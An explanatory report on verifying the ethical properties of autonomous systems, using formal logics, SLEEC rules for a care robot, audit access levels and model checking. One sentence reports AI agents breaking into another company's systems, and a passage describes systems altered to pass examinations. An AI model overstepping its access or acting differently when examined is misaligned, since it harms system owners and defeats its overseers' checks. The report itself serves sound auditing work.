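# How outside examiners can verify the ethical properties of autonomous systems: formal rules, tests for bias, and access

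## What an outside examiner is asked to check

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and others include care robots and software agents that write code or move money on someone's behalf. Developers often claim that such a system meets a moral standard, such as treating loan applicants fairly or keeping patients' information private. To check such a claim, an outside examiner can draw on software engineering, which has long had ways to prove and test what programs do, and on auditing, in which an independent party examines an organisation's claims about itself.

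An examiner might be asked to check a home-care robot like the running example in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026). In a research project called ALMI, engineers gave a TIAGo, PAL Robotics' mobile robot with an arm, software for perception, speech recognition and planning so that it could support a person at home who has mild cognitive and physical impairments. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose two tasks for the prototype: helping the user cook a simple pasta dish, and calling emergency support if the user is lying on the floor or a fire breaks out. Published guidelines on AI ethics then led the project to add a check on whether a fallen user agrees to the call.

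Suppose a company sold a robot like ALMI, a research prototype, and told buyers that it respects the user's autonomy. An inspector could not test that claim as it stands. She would need an ethical property, which is a statement about how a system should behave on moral grounds that is precise enough to be true or false of that system. Calinescu and colleagues use the user's assent as a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can detect assent by voice recognition. One candidate property is that if a user falls and refuses a call for help, the robot waits a set time before making one. An inspector can test this by staging a fall and a refusal and watching what the robot does. She should also note what the proxy leaves out, since a robot could honour every refusal after a fall and still interrupt its user whenever a meal was due.

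*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), a position paper by philosophers and engineers, describes the stages of an examiner's work in three terms that recur throughout the field. Specification states what a system should do in given circumstances, verification checks that the system does it, and validation checks that the requirements are what people actually want. A specification is formal if it is written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Verification and validation can fail separately. If the care robot had a rule against calling for help without assent, it would abandon an unconscious user, who cannot assent. This is a failure of validation, because the rule itself is wrong. In another example from Calinescu and colleagues, a robot finishes fetching ingredients before it reacts to a fall and so calls for help too late. Here verification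 fails, because the time limit is sensible but the robot's design breaks it.

Policy writers use "verification" more loosely than engineers do. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) call a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and argument can bear on how likely it is to be true. They focus on claims that nobody is likely to establish with certainty. In this report, verification has the broader sense of checking, by any means, that a system meets its stated requirements. Formal verification is narrower and uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search over a model of the system.

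Bias is one of the most important properties to check. It is a systematic difference, unjustified under a stated standard, in how a system treats or affects groups or individuals. If the robot's speech recogniser missed refusals more often from people whose speech was slurred after a stroke, the robot would override those users more than others. An inspector who tested the robot only with clear speakers would miss this difference.

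A third-party auditor is independent of both the developer and the system's users. The second condition comes from a standards definition, Electropedia's entry *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), which requires independence from the provider of the object and from "user interests in that object". That would rule out a chain of care homes auditing robots it had already bought. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use the term more narrowly. They call an independent firm an "external" auditor if the company hires it, and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists, non-profits and others whom the company did not hire. The wider definition applies here, so a hired firm can qualify, but its independence deserves closer scrutiny because the company pays it. For this reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*,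 a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also argue against relying on the company's own staff, partly because insiders share blind spots and partly because a company with a launch date can press its safety team to narrow a review or sign off early.

### Proof, testing and monitoring

An examiner can check whether a system obeys its rules in three main ways: formal verification, testing and runtime monitoring. Formal verification covers every case in a mathematical model of the system. Its most common form, model checking, automatically searches every reachable state of the model for violations. The result applies to the real system only as far as the model matches it. Testing runs the system itself in chosen situations, with real sensors and surroundings if necessary, but does not show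 what happens in untested situations. A runtime monitor is a component that watches the system while it works and reports or blocks rule violations. It covers any situation that arises, provided the sensors detect it.

None of these is likely to be enough alone. Charisi and colleagues think it is unrealistic to fully verify a complete, complex system formally, because of its size and because parts that learn from data do not come with rules that a prover can read. They do think engineers can prove things about a system's core parts and its outputs.

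Monitoring a system's ethical rules can also miss risks that are handled by its other software. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes nine ethical rules that constrain a healthcare robot while it leads a user through physical exercises. Under one rule, the robot encourages a user who does fewer repetitions than expected. If it has already encouraged her, it asks how she feels and whether she would like a rest. The design deliberately leaves severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary mission software instead of the ethical rules. That may well be sound engineering, but an examiner who checked only the nine rules would miss how the robot responds to these problems, when a mistake could do the most harm.

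### Who wants the answer

The examiner's report will have several kinds of reader. Charisi and colleagues argue that the right way to specify and verify ethical behaviour depends on who will use the results, and they single out three groups: developers, users or owners, and regulators and insurers.

Developers already know how the machine works internally. They need help finding where it still goes wrong, so a single trace of events that ends in a late emergency call is more useful to them than a certificate.

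A user wants to know that the robot is safe and that it follows her own norms, within the law. She also needs an honest account of what it can do, because trusting it too much is as hazardous as trusting it too little. Charisi and colleagues worry about early marketing that plays up a product's abilities and, particularly in assisted living, about robots that only appear experienced or sympathetic. The person the robot serves may also want something different from the person who bought it. Charisi and colleagues cite a poll on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, in which the answer depended on who owned the robot. If an inspector reports only that the robot passed, neither person learns whose wishes it puts first.

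Regulators have to judge many products against common standards, and after an accident they need to reconstruct what happened. Insurers want to know who will be liable, and Charisi and colleagues expect liability to divide among the maker, the operator and the surroundings in complicated ways. Insurers also need some idea of how often accidents happen and how severe they are. Autopilot software in aviation is judged by accidents per mile flown, but Charisi and colleagues doubt that a single rate carries over to other autonomous systems, since a car crash and an airliner crash differ so much in severity and in the number of people involved. Proving that a rule holds in a model does not give insurers an accident rate. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, some insurers have responded to the lack of data by excluding AI-related harms altogether, and Brundage and colleagues hope that standardised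 audit findings would let them set prices instead.

There may therefore be no single answer to how much confidence is enough. Charisi and colleagues suggest letting the regulator, manufacturer or user decide, as long as each can see how far the checking went. The inspector's report therefore has to state which parts she proved, which she tested and which she took on trust.

### What the examiner gets to see

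How much an examiner can check depends on their access to the system. The usual terms for levels of access come from security and software testing, and most later writers cite or amend the version in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. To test the care robot, the auditor would lie on the floor, say "no" and time what the robot does next. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability that the speech recogniser assigned to "no". With white-box access, the auditor can see the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and all its activations (the intermediate values it computes to produce an output). Casper and colleagues also count the ability to retrain the model on further examples as part of white-box access.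 Outside-the-box access covers the training data, source code, documents and logs around the model. For the robot, these might include the recordings used to train the recogniser, or the minutes of the meeting that settled how long a refusal should hold.

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. The analogy is useful, but a care robot contains several models and a lot of ordinary code, and an auditor may have deep access to one part and none to another.

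Authors draw the boundaries between white-, grey-, and black-box access in different places. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a paper on investigating AI systems after an incident, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use "grey-box" for the position of a firm that runs someone else's model and holds the logs and the instructions given to it, but not the model itself. This usage has little to do with the model's internal signals.

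| | Grey-box access includes | White-box access includes | Where training data falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Some internal signals, such as activations or output probabilities | Weights, activations, gradients, fine-tuning | Outside the box |
| Cen and Alur | Output probabilities, for example | Weights, training procedure, source code | Usually not in white-box access |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Logs, prompts, stored documents, records of tool use | Weights, training settings, training data | White-box |
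| Brundage and colleagues, 2026 | Raw output scores, written reasoning steps, samples of internal logs | Weights, architecture, training data | White-box |

Readers of an audit report need to know which definition it uses, because a company that promises "white-box access" is offering its training data under two of these definitions but not under the other two. This report follows Casper and colleagues in treating training data, source code and logs as "outside-the-box" access, which an auditor can have without seeing the model's weights.

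An auditor's role is a poor guide to what the auditor has seen. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties grey-box, and outside researchers black-box. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun define access by what an investigator can obtain, since the same party may hold different material in different cases. A description of an auditor's access should also include the time allowed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as separate from access to the model and information about it, and notes that outside testers of the most capable models often get days rather than weeks.

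### The questions in order

The inspector can now put her questions in a sensible order, in which a bad answer early on spoils the later ones.

An examiner needs to know exactly what is being claimed, because two competent examiners can disagree about the same data if they judge it by different standards. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists found it unfair by one statistical definition, and its developer defended it by another. The examiner should get the maker to commit to a definition of the property it claims before she collects any evidence.

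An examiner who is asked whether a system's rules are the right ones has no definitive list to compare them with. Charisi and colleagues observe that BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, sets out the issues designers should consider but does not prescribe the requirements. They expect requirements to come from regulators, designers and the user's own preferences. Validating the rules therefore means consulting people, including those who will live with the robot.

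*Does the system follow the rules?* Proof, testing and monitoring address this question, which is the one technical papers mostly discuss. It is worth asking only about rules that have passed the previous check.

One question is whether the examiner had enough access to reach a conclusion. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that access must match the scope of the audit and the behaviour in question, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the value of access varies with the task. Examiners do not always get the access they need. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the only outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

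An outside examiner is asked to check whether the system examined is the one in use. Documents are not enough for this, because the same training data or training procedure can yield models that behave quite differently, as Cen and Alur note. The examiner needs the finished model to see how the system will act. Even then, the maker may have altered it for the examination. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Systems also change after an examination, even when the maker is honest. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

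The care robot is exposed to this because Calinescu and colleagues keep its ethical rules separate from its core software, so that engineers can update them without retraining the whole system. This helps when emergency procedures change, but the robot may be running different rules in June from the ones an inspector approved in May. The inspector would need a way to confirm which version is running. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this as an open research problem for AI models that outsiders can access only through inputs and outputs.

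## Writing ethical requirements as formal rules, and checking that they are the right rules

To turn respect for a user's autonomy into a formal rule, people have to agree on what the robot must do or avoid, and someone then has to write that as a formula. The people may agree on a foolish requirement, or the formula may mean something none of them intended.

### Logics of time and duty

Many ethical requirements concern when things happen, and temporal logic can express these. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. The formula □p means "always p": the statement p is true now and at every later moment. The formula ◇p means "eventually p": p is true now or at some later moment. A promise to call for help eventually is worth little to someone in a burning flat, so engineers also put time limits on the operator, and ◇[0,2] p means that p becomes true within two minutes. A fire rule for the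 care robot could then be:

□ (SmokeDetectorAlarm → ◇[0,2] CallEmergencySupport)

In words, whenever the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support within two minutes.

Some requirements concern the order of events rather than their speed. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026), a proposal for building checkable ethical properties into the development of AI, would require an agent to have a person's authorisation before it does anything dangerous. The formula is `always (dangerous_action -> authorized)`, and a separate component makes "authorized" true only after a person has validly approved. The formula can be this short because that component determines whether there is a valid approval, so an examiner has to inspect the component too.

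Drechsler and Plump take their notation from the Property Specification Language (PSL), which chip designers use to state what a circuit must do. For a response to a threat to life, they write `next_a[1..2](assistance)`. In standard PSL the "a" stands for "all", so the formula requires assistance at both of the next two steps, while `next_e` would require it at one or more of them. Their English explanation, that assistance must come in the specified window, fits both formulas.

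Deontic logic deals with what ought to happen. Its basic operator, O, stands for a duty: Op means that the agent ought to bring about p. An action is forbidden if there is a duty not to do it (O¬p), and permitted if there is no such duty (¬O¬p). A rule to protect refusals could be:

UserRefuses → O ¬CallEmergencySupport

In words, if the user refuses, the robot has a duty not to call emergency support.

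When a robot breaks a rule written in temporal logic, the formula is false of that robot. In deontic logic, a duty still holds after the robot breaches it, so a rule-writer can add what the robot owes the user afterwards, such as telling her carer that it called against her wishes. Standard deontic logic also rules out having a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. If a smoke alarm creates a duty to call while the user's refusal creates a duty not to, the formulas show the contradiction. Engineers can combine the two logics to express duties that hold over time. Drechsler and Plump cite work by Priya and Rao, who did this for COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants, and for systems that predict loan outcomes.

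### From a principle to a SLEEC rule

Few carers or lawyers can read such formulas. Calinescu and colleagues therefore have people write SLEEC rules, conditional statements of a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural requirement and its exceptions. The rules look like stilted English, but software can translate them into formal logic. They are part of a five-stage process. If any stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one or stops the project.

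The process begins with a list of the agent's capabilities. Some of these raise ethical questions. For example, a camera that can detect a fall can also film the user and her visitors. Other capabilities are added because an ethical principle requires them. If a robot can tell that a patient is unwell, a duty of care means it also needs a way to alert staff. For ALMI, researchers used the principles of beneficence and autonomy to add a meal-time reminder, a check on whether the user is busy with something the robot should not interrupt, and a way to postpone the reminder. The list distinguishes events, which happen at an instant (HumanOnFloor), from measures, which the agent reads when it needs them (humanAssents).

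The next step is elicitation. Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users identify the principles that apply to the agent, drawing on law, professional codes, religious doctrine and custom. For each principle, they look for a proxy that the agent can act on. For example, assent can be a proxy for autonomy. They then go through the agent's capabilities, consider the purpose of each in light of the proxies, and write rules.

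A basic rule has a trigger and a response, with an optional extra condition and an optional time limit for the response. Exceptions, which Calinescu and colleagues call defeaters, follow the word "unless". If several defeaters apply at once, the outermost one determines what the agent does. If that defeater has no response of its own, the whole rule lapses. The three sample rules for ALMI follow.

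| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | If userOccupied: RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | If not humanAssents: no call for 4 minutes |

Calinescu and colleagues want the project to stop if the participants cannot find a workable combination of capabilities and rules, and they count a cancellation for this reason as a good result. An outside examiner has reason to ask for the records of this stage, because they would show who took part and which proposals the group dropped, and she could not learn either from the finished rules.

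### Where the smoke rule and the fall rule collide

Rules from people with such different training tend to clash, and the third stage is to check them for four kinds of fault. Two rules *conflict* if no possible agent could always obey both. A rule is *redundant* if obeying another rule always means obeying it too. For example, a five-minute limit on calling after a smoke alarm would be redundant alongside R2. A rule set is *insufficient* if it allows behaviour that people want to prevent, and *over-restrictive* if it blocks something the agent is there to do.

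R2 and R3 can conflict. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, so R3 forbids any call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute *t*, R2 requires a call between minutes *t* and *t* + 2. If the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall, this window ends before the ban does, so the robot cannot obey both rules. If it sounds at exactly minute 2, the robot can obey both only if the ban excludes minute 4 itself. If it sounds at minute 3, the robot can obey both by calling between minutes 4 and 5.

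The prose and the table in Calinescu and colleagues' paper give different figures. The prose describes a three-minute ban and a conflict whenever the alarm follows the fall within three minutes, but a three-minute ban would cause a conflict only in the first minute. The slip does not harm their argument, but an examiner who took test times from the prose could stage an alarm at two and a half minutes and expect a conflict that would not occur.

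Their repair cuts the ban to one minute. Even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall, the robot can still call between minutes 1 and 2. The repair works less well if the alarm comes first. Suppose the robot waits a minute and a half after the alarm, and the user then falls and refuses. The new ban lasts until two and a half minutes after the alarm, half a minute past the deadline for calling. A robot that calls as soon as it is allowed to avoids this problem, so the rules do not conflict by the strict definition. But an engineer who assumed the robot could call at any time within the two minutes could still build one that cannot meet the deadline without breaking the ban.

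The shorter ban also has a drawback for the user. If she is conscious and says no, her refusal holds for one minute instead of four, even when nothing is burning. After that, the revised rule neither requires nor forbids a call. Letting the smoke rule override the fall rule would have kept the four-minute ban for ordinary falls.

A model checker called FDR finds conflicts and redundancies by comparing rules in pairs. Insufficiency and over-restrictiveness depend on the whole rule set, so Calinescu and colleagues use a different tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, to find them. The people involved also give this tool a list of "concerns", which are behaviours the agent must avoid, and a list of "facts", which are functions the agent must still be able to perform. When the rules fail, the tool produces a proof of why and translates it back into the rule language.

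This tool exposes R3's fault with unconscious users. The condition "not humanAssents" covers silence as well as refusal, so the robot cannot call help for someone who cannot answer without breaking R3. The repair adds a measure, userResponsive, and limits the ban to users who are responsive and do not assent. The robot then needs a way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the user replies. The tool can find such a fault only if somebody has listed helping an unconscious person among the robot's necessary functions, and it can report a harm as an insufficiency only if somebody has put that harm on the list of concerns.

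The written rules also don't fully match the description of how the robot would apply them. Calinescu and colleagues describe a runtime guardrail for R3 that blocks a call without assent unless a smoke alarm takes priority. Their revised rules don't include that priority, and the description leaves out the new condition about responsiveness. This is just a loose summary in a research paper, but if a product had the same mismatch, an inspector who approved the rule table would have approved different rules from the ones the robot follows.

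### Ranked properties instead of exceptions

Rules with exceptions get longer as people think of more cases. Drechsler and Plump write no exceptions at all. In their framework each ethical property has a priority number and a marker for whether it is a hard rule. For a candidate action *a*, the violation value *v*ᵢ(*a*) is 1 if the action breaks property *i* and 0 if it does not. The program adds up the violations at each priority level Π:

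V_Π(*a*) = the sum of *v*ᵢ(*a*) over all properties *i* with priority Π

It then compares two actions level by level, starting with the highest priority. At the first level where their totals differ, it prefers the action with fewer violations and ignores all lower levels. The priority numbers only set the order of the levels, so a priority of 100 does not count twice as much as a priority of 50.

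In the main example, an attacker asks where someone is. A truthful answer breaks the rule against endangering a life, which has priority 100, and a false answer breaks the rule of truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program therefore selects the lie, although no rule permits lying to save a life. It still records the lie as a violation, which it would not do if the truthfulness rule contained an exception for such cases.

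The same ranking would settle ALMI's conflict without specifying a number of minutes. If there is a fire in the flat, failing to call endangers life, while calling overrides the user's autonomy, which ranks lower at priority 70, so the robot calls. An ordinary fall is harder to handle. If the software marks leaving someone on the floor as a danger to life, the robot calls every time, however slight the danger, and the user's refusal never counts. Autonomy decides only between actions that are equal on life and serious harm. Drechsler and Plump concede that a total order may be too rigid, and suggest thresholds or priorities that vary with context. Someone would then have to judge how much risk counts as danger, a judgement that R3 expressed as a number of minutes.

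Hard rules override every ranked property, so the program rejects an action that breaks a hard rule whenever an alternative breaks none. Drechsler and Plump make non-discrimination a hard rule and illustrate it with an alternative that causes only a minor inconvenience. Their table does not make protection of life a hard rule, so under the same algorithm an agent would let someone die rather than use a discriminatory criterion. They present the table as an illustration and don't claim it is right, but a company could easily adopt something like it without noticing this consequence. An outsider who had the table could find the problem in a few minutes.

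If two actions have equal totals at every level, the program reports that the ethical model ranks neither above the other. The agent can then ask a person, or the designers can add a property. Drechsler and Plump object to hidden tie-breakers, which would give a false impression of certainty. A list of reported ties would also show an examiner which cases the maker has not thought through.

The program does not observe the world directly, so another component has to decide whether a sales pitch manipulates the customer or a manoeuvre endangers a life. Any mistake that component makes carries over into the comparison. Drechsler and Plump accept this limit, which also applies to formal verification of hardware.

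### Conditions without a sharp edge

Words such as "distressed" raise a different difficulty because they apply to a greater or lesser degree. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. In its example, a user asks a robot to open the curtains. The robot opens them if she is dressed, but if she is undressed it keeps them closed to protect her privacy, unless she is highly distressed. The paper also replaces "unless" with an explicit if–then–else chain, because logicians disagree about how to interpret "unless" when several exceptions follow one another.

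The user assigns values to kinds of clothing and sets a threshold for being dressed, which is 0.8 in the example. A T-shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) together meet the threshold, as does a nightgown (0.8) alone. The robot combines the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature into a distress score. In the worked example, the score is 0.635, above the 0.6 threshold for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

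Once someone has fixed the numbers, an examiner can test the rule like any other. But the moral judgement now lies in the choice of threshold and bodily signs. Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold at 0.6 because "high" begins to outweigh "medium" there in their scoring, which is no evidence about when a person would want to give up her privacy for daylight. Someone flushed from exercise might also score as distressed.

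### A German statute as a formula

Lawmakers have written at least one ethical requirement with nearly enough precision to formalise. In July 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*) to allow driverless cars in approved areas. Section 1e(2) no. 2 requires these cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives further by personal characteristics. The original wording appears in the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), and became law almost unchanged, according to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023).

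To write the last requirement as a formula, let *p* stand for the personal characteristics of the people in danger, and *x* for everything else about the situation, such as positions, speeds and the state of the road. Let A(*x*, *p*) be the manoeuvre that the car chooses. Then:

for every *x* in which danger to human life is unavoidable, and for all *p* and *p*′: A(*x*, *p*) = A(*x*, *p*′)

In words, changing only the personal characteristics must not change the action. Definitions of fairness for lending and hiring use formulas of the same form. Unlike the smoke rule, this rule compares two runs of the system, so the log of a single crash cannot show a breach. An examiner has to replay the situation, probably in simulation, with an old man in place of a young woman and everything else the same.

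Keeping everything else the same is difficult. The Act does not list the characteristics, but the government's Ethics Commission, whose 2017 report led to the Act, named age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. Someone's age affects how fast they can jump clear, and a car may need to predict this to avoid hitting them. The formula forbids any influence of age on the manoeuvre, so it is stricter than the statute, which forbids only weighing lives by age. A rule-writer could bring the formula closer to the statute by counting walking speed as part of *x*, but age would then affect the car's choice indirectly, and somebody would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

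The number of people in danger plainly belongs in *x*, but the law does not settle how it should count. Rule 9 of the Ethics Commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Kirchmair points out that the Act contains neither a general ban on offsetting nor a duty to save the greater number. A car that swerves away from five people and kills one could satisfy the formula, and so could a car that does not swerve. Kirchmair thinks this gap keeps the Act from being a model for other countries, partly because surveys of the public find strong support for saving more lives. After a Mercedes representative said that the company's cars would put their occupants first, a 2022 decree prohibited cars from ranking the lives of other road users below those of their occupants.

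Under the bill, the manufacturer must also make a binding declaration to the federal motor authority that its vehicle meets the requirements of Section 1e(2). A formula would give the authority something definite to test that declaration against.

### Checking that the rules are the right ones

A formal rule can be precise and consistent but still be wrong. One common safeguard is to show the rules to the people they affect and get their approval. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that this is not enough, citing one of their own mistakes as evidence.

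One reasoning system for a smart home could turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine with roots in Catholic theology about actions that have both good and bad consequences. The principle requires that the good outweigh the bad overall and that no bad consequence be the means to a good one. The system's designers gave the lights being on a value of −1, because lighting uses resources, and people being safe a value of +10. They expected that in a fire at night the house would turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, for a total of +9.

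The system did not evacuate the house. The software finds causes by supposing that one fact were different and checking whether another would still hold. With the lights off, people could not see to leave and would not be safe, so the software counted the lights being on as a cause of safety. But the lights being on also had a negative value, so the plan used a bad consequence as the means to a good one, and the system ruled it out. In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher publish, the plan also breaks the condition that no intended consequence may have a negative value, because the lights being on is the intended consequence of switching them on.

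Each line of that model looks reasonable by itself. Electricity costs money, and people need light to find the door. A resident who read the model in plain English would probably have approved it, as its designers did. When the designers first described the system, they could not agree on a satisfactory repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a separate result of the lights being on, so that it no longer lies on the model's path to safety.

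They divide the properties worth proving into two classes. One concerns whether the software applies its ethical theory correctly, which often means always choosing the least bad option. In a project with a robot that steered people away from danger, they used Asimov's three laws of robotics as a trial ethical code, though they knew it was flawed. A model checker examined every way the laws could rank two or three possible tasks. It confirmed that the robot chose a task that broke the third law, which requires a robot to protect itself, only when every other task broke the first or second. The proof does not establish whether robots should follow Asimov's laws.

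The other class concerns whether the rules themselves are right, and to check this the examiner needs scenarios with an agreed answer. Some scenarios are general. For example, the house should attempt an evacuation whenever there is a fire, day or night, whatever else is happening. For a more specific scenario, Dennis and Fisher describe an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing and ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to itself and damage to property. It may have up to four landing sites to choose from: an empty field, a field with people in it, a field under power lines and an empty public road. They checked every combination of available sites to see, for example, that the aircraft used the road only when the empty field was unavailable.

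Even in this small example, the four principles do not rank landing on the road against landing under the power lines, because both count only as damage to property. Most people would want to know which is more likely to hurt someone. Scenario checks also need an agreed answer to compare against. They can detect that a house failed to respond to a fire, because nobody disputes what it should have done, but they cannot settle a dilemma on which people disagree.

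### Letting stakeholders adjust the test

When people do disagree, an examiner can test a system against each person's view separately. *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, by Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, proposes doing this by adjusting the oracle, the part of a test that decides whether the system passed. Software generates scenarios that put ethical principles in conflict, runs the system on them and gives each result a verdict. A stakeholder reviews a selection of the results and marks the verdicts they reject. A learning program then revises the oracle, and the cycle repeats until the stakeholder has no more objections. The system may still fail many of the tests after the stakeholder has accepted the verdicts.

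Their example is a driverless car with an ambulance behind it. Failing to give way has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. The oracle calculates the best value the car could have achieved, subtracts the value of what it did, and passes the car if the difference is no more than a tolerance, ε. If the car blocks the ambulance to avoid scraping another vehicle, the best available value was −0.5 and the car got −1. Akintunde and colleagues count this difference of 0.5 as a failure. If giving way would have meant hitting a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance was the best option, so the difference is 0 and the car passes.

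These verdicts depend on the values and the tolerance, ε, that people chose. With ε at 0.5, the car that blocked the ambulance to avoid damaging another car would pass. It would also pass if a stakeholder valued damage to another car at −1.5, because blocking the ambulance would then be the better choice. An examiner who reports a pass rate should publish the values and the tolerance with it.

The approach needs only black-box access, and Akintunde and colleagues want it to serve people who have little say in how companies design such systems. A cyclists' group, for example, could build an oracle from its own judgements and use it in an argument with a manufacturer. An oracle that learns from people's judgements will also learn their prejudices. Akintunde and colleagues do not aim to resolve disagreements between groups, and they offer no method for merging several groups' oracles into one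 verdict. Their work is an initial proposal without results from a real vehicle, so it is unclear how many verdicts people would have to review before an oracle matched their views on cases they had not seen.

The ethical Turing test is an older approach that uses an expert's choices as the standard. As Charisi and colleagues describe it, the system and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the system passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. In the original version, which Allen and colleagues introduced in 2000, an observer compares a machine's behaviour with a human's without knowing which is which. Anderson and Anderson later put a version into practice. The test suits systems that learn from data because examiners don't need written rules to inspect.

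Charisi and colleagues think that every objection to Turing's original test also applies to a test that compares a system's choices with an ethicist's. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether imitating a person's answers shows anything about what produces them, and a system could match an ethicist's choices for bad reasons, then choose wrongly in the next case. Ethicists also disagree with one another, so the result depends on which one the examiner hires. A high rate of agreement may also hide the cases that matter most. A care robot that matched the expert on 98 out of 100 dilemmas would still be unacceptable if, in the other two, it left someone who had fallen to die.

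### Whether ethics can be written down

Some objections apply to any attempt to write ethics as rules. Charisi and colleagues observe that moral guidelines are abstract and that their terms change meaning with context. A programmer has to choose one interpretation of a word like "harm". Choosing a set of principles also settles long-standing philosophical disputes ad hoc. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and admit that nobody has a formal criterion for when a rule set is sufficient. The German Ethics Commission similarly says in its Rule 8 that true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend on the actual situation and that nobody can program them in a way that is ethically beyond question.

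Drechsler and Plump accept much of this. They claim only that a formal model makes a chosen ethics open to inspection, not that the ethics is correct. Two hospitals could run the same reasoning program but rank privacy differently, and anyone could see the difference and work out which patients it would affect. If the hospitals numbered each version of their rankings, outsiders could also see when a priority changed.

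This reply is persuasive partly because the alternatives involve the same choices. Charisi and colleagues point out that even when a system learns its behaviour from examples, its designers decide which features of a situation it takes into account. If they include consequences but leave out motives, they have already favoured some moral theories over others, and few outsiders would think to look for that in the choice of features.

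People can inspect a rule set without understanding it. The smart home's model was fully explicit, yet its designers still did not see that it would leave residents in a burning house. Makers that publish their rules should therefore also publish worked scenarios, so that residents who cannot read formulas can at least find out what the house does when there is a fire at night.

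## Checking a system against its ethical rules

Once people have settled the rules, an examiner has to check whether the system follows them. Researchers have mostly tried this on small laboratory robots and simulated aircraft. Some used model checking, while others added software that makes the robot follow the rules as it runs.

### Searching every state

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 conference paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an uncrewed aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The uncrewed aircraft's software has four duties, numbered from least to most serious to break: not to damage itself (1), not to hit airport equipment (2), not to hit people (3) and not to hit a crewed aircraft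 (4). A route planner suggests three routes and lists the duties each might break. Turning left risks breaking duties 1 and 2, turning right risks breaking 1 and 3, and going straight on risks breaking only duty 4.

The software looks at the worst duty that each route might break and picks the route where that duty ranks lowest, so the aircraft turns left. If routes tie, it counts the duties at risk level by level, much as Drechsler and Plump's program does. An engineer who wanted to check the choice could write this requirement:

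□ (the aircraft takes route *p* → every other open route risks a duty ranked at least as high as the worst that *p* risks)

Suppose each route may be open or blocked when the brakes fail. That gives eight states, few enough to list. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a programmer mistakenly wrote software that picks the route with the fewest duties at risk.

| Open routes | Choice by worst duty | Choice by number of duties |
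|---|---|---|
| Left, right, straight on | Left | Straight on (violation) |
| Left, right | Left | A tie (violation if right) |
| Left, straight on | Left | Straight on (violation) |
| Right, straight on | Right | Straight on (violation) |
| One route only (three states) | That route | That route |
| None | No route | No route |

A model checker works through such states automatically. With the faulty software, it would stop at the first row and report how the violation happened: the brakes fail, all three routes are open, and the aircraft heads for the crewed one. A tester who tried only cases with the way ahead blocked could easily miss this. With the correct software, the model checker finds no violation in any of the eight states. Since the model has no other states, this proves that the model meets the requirement.

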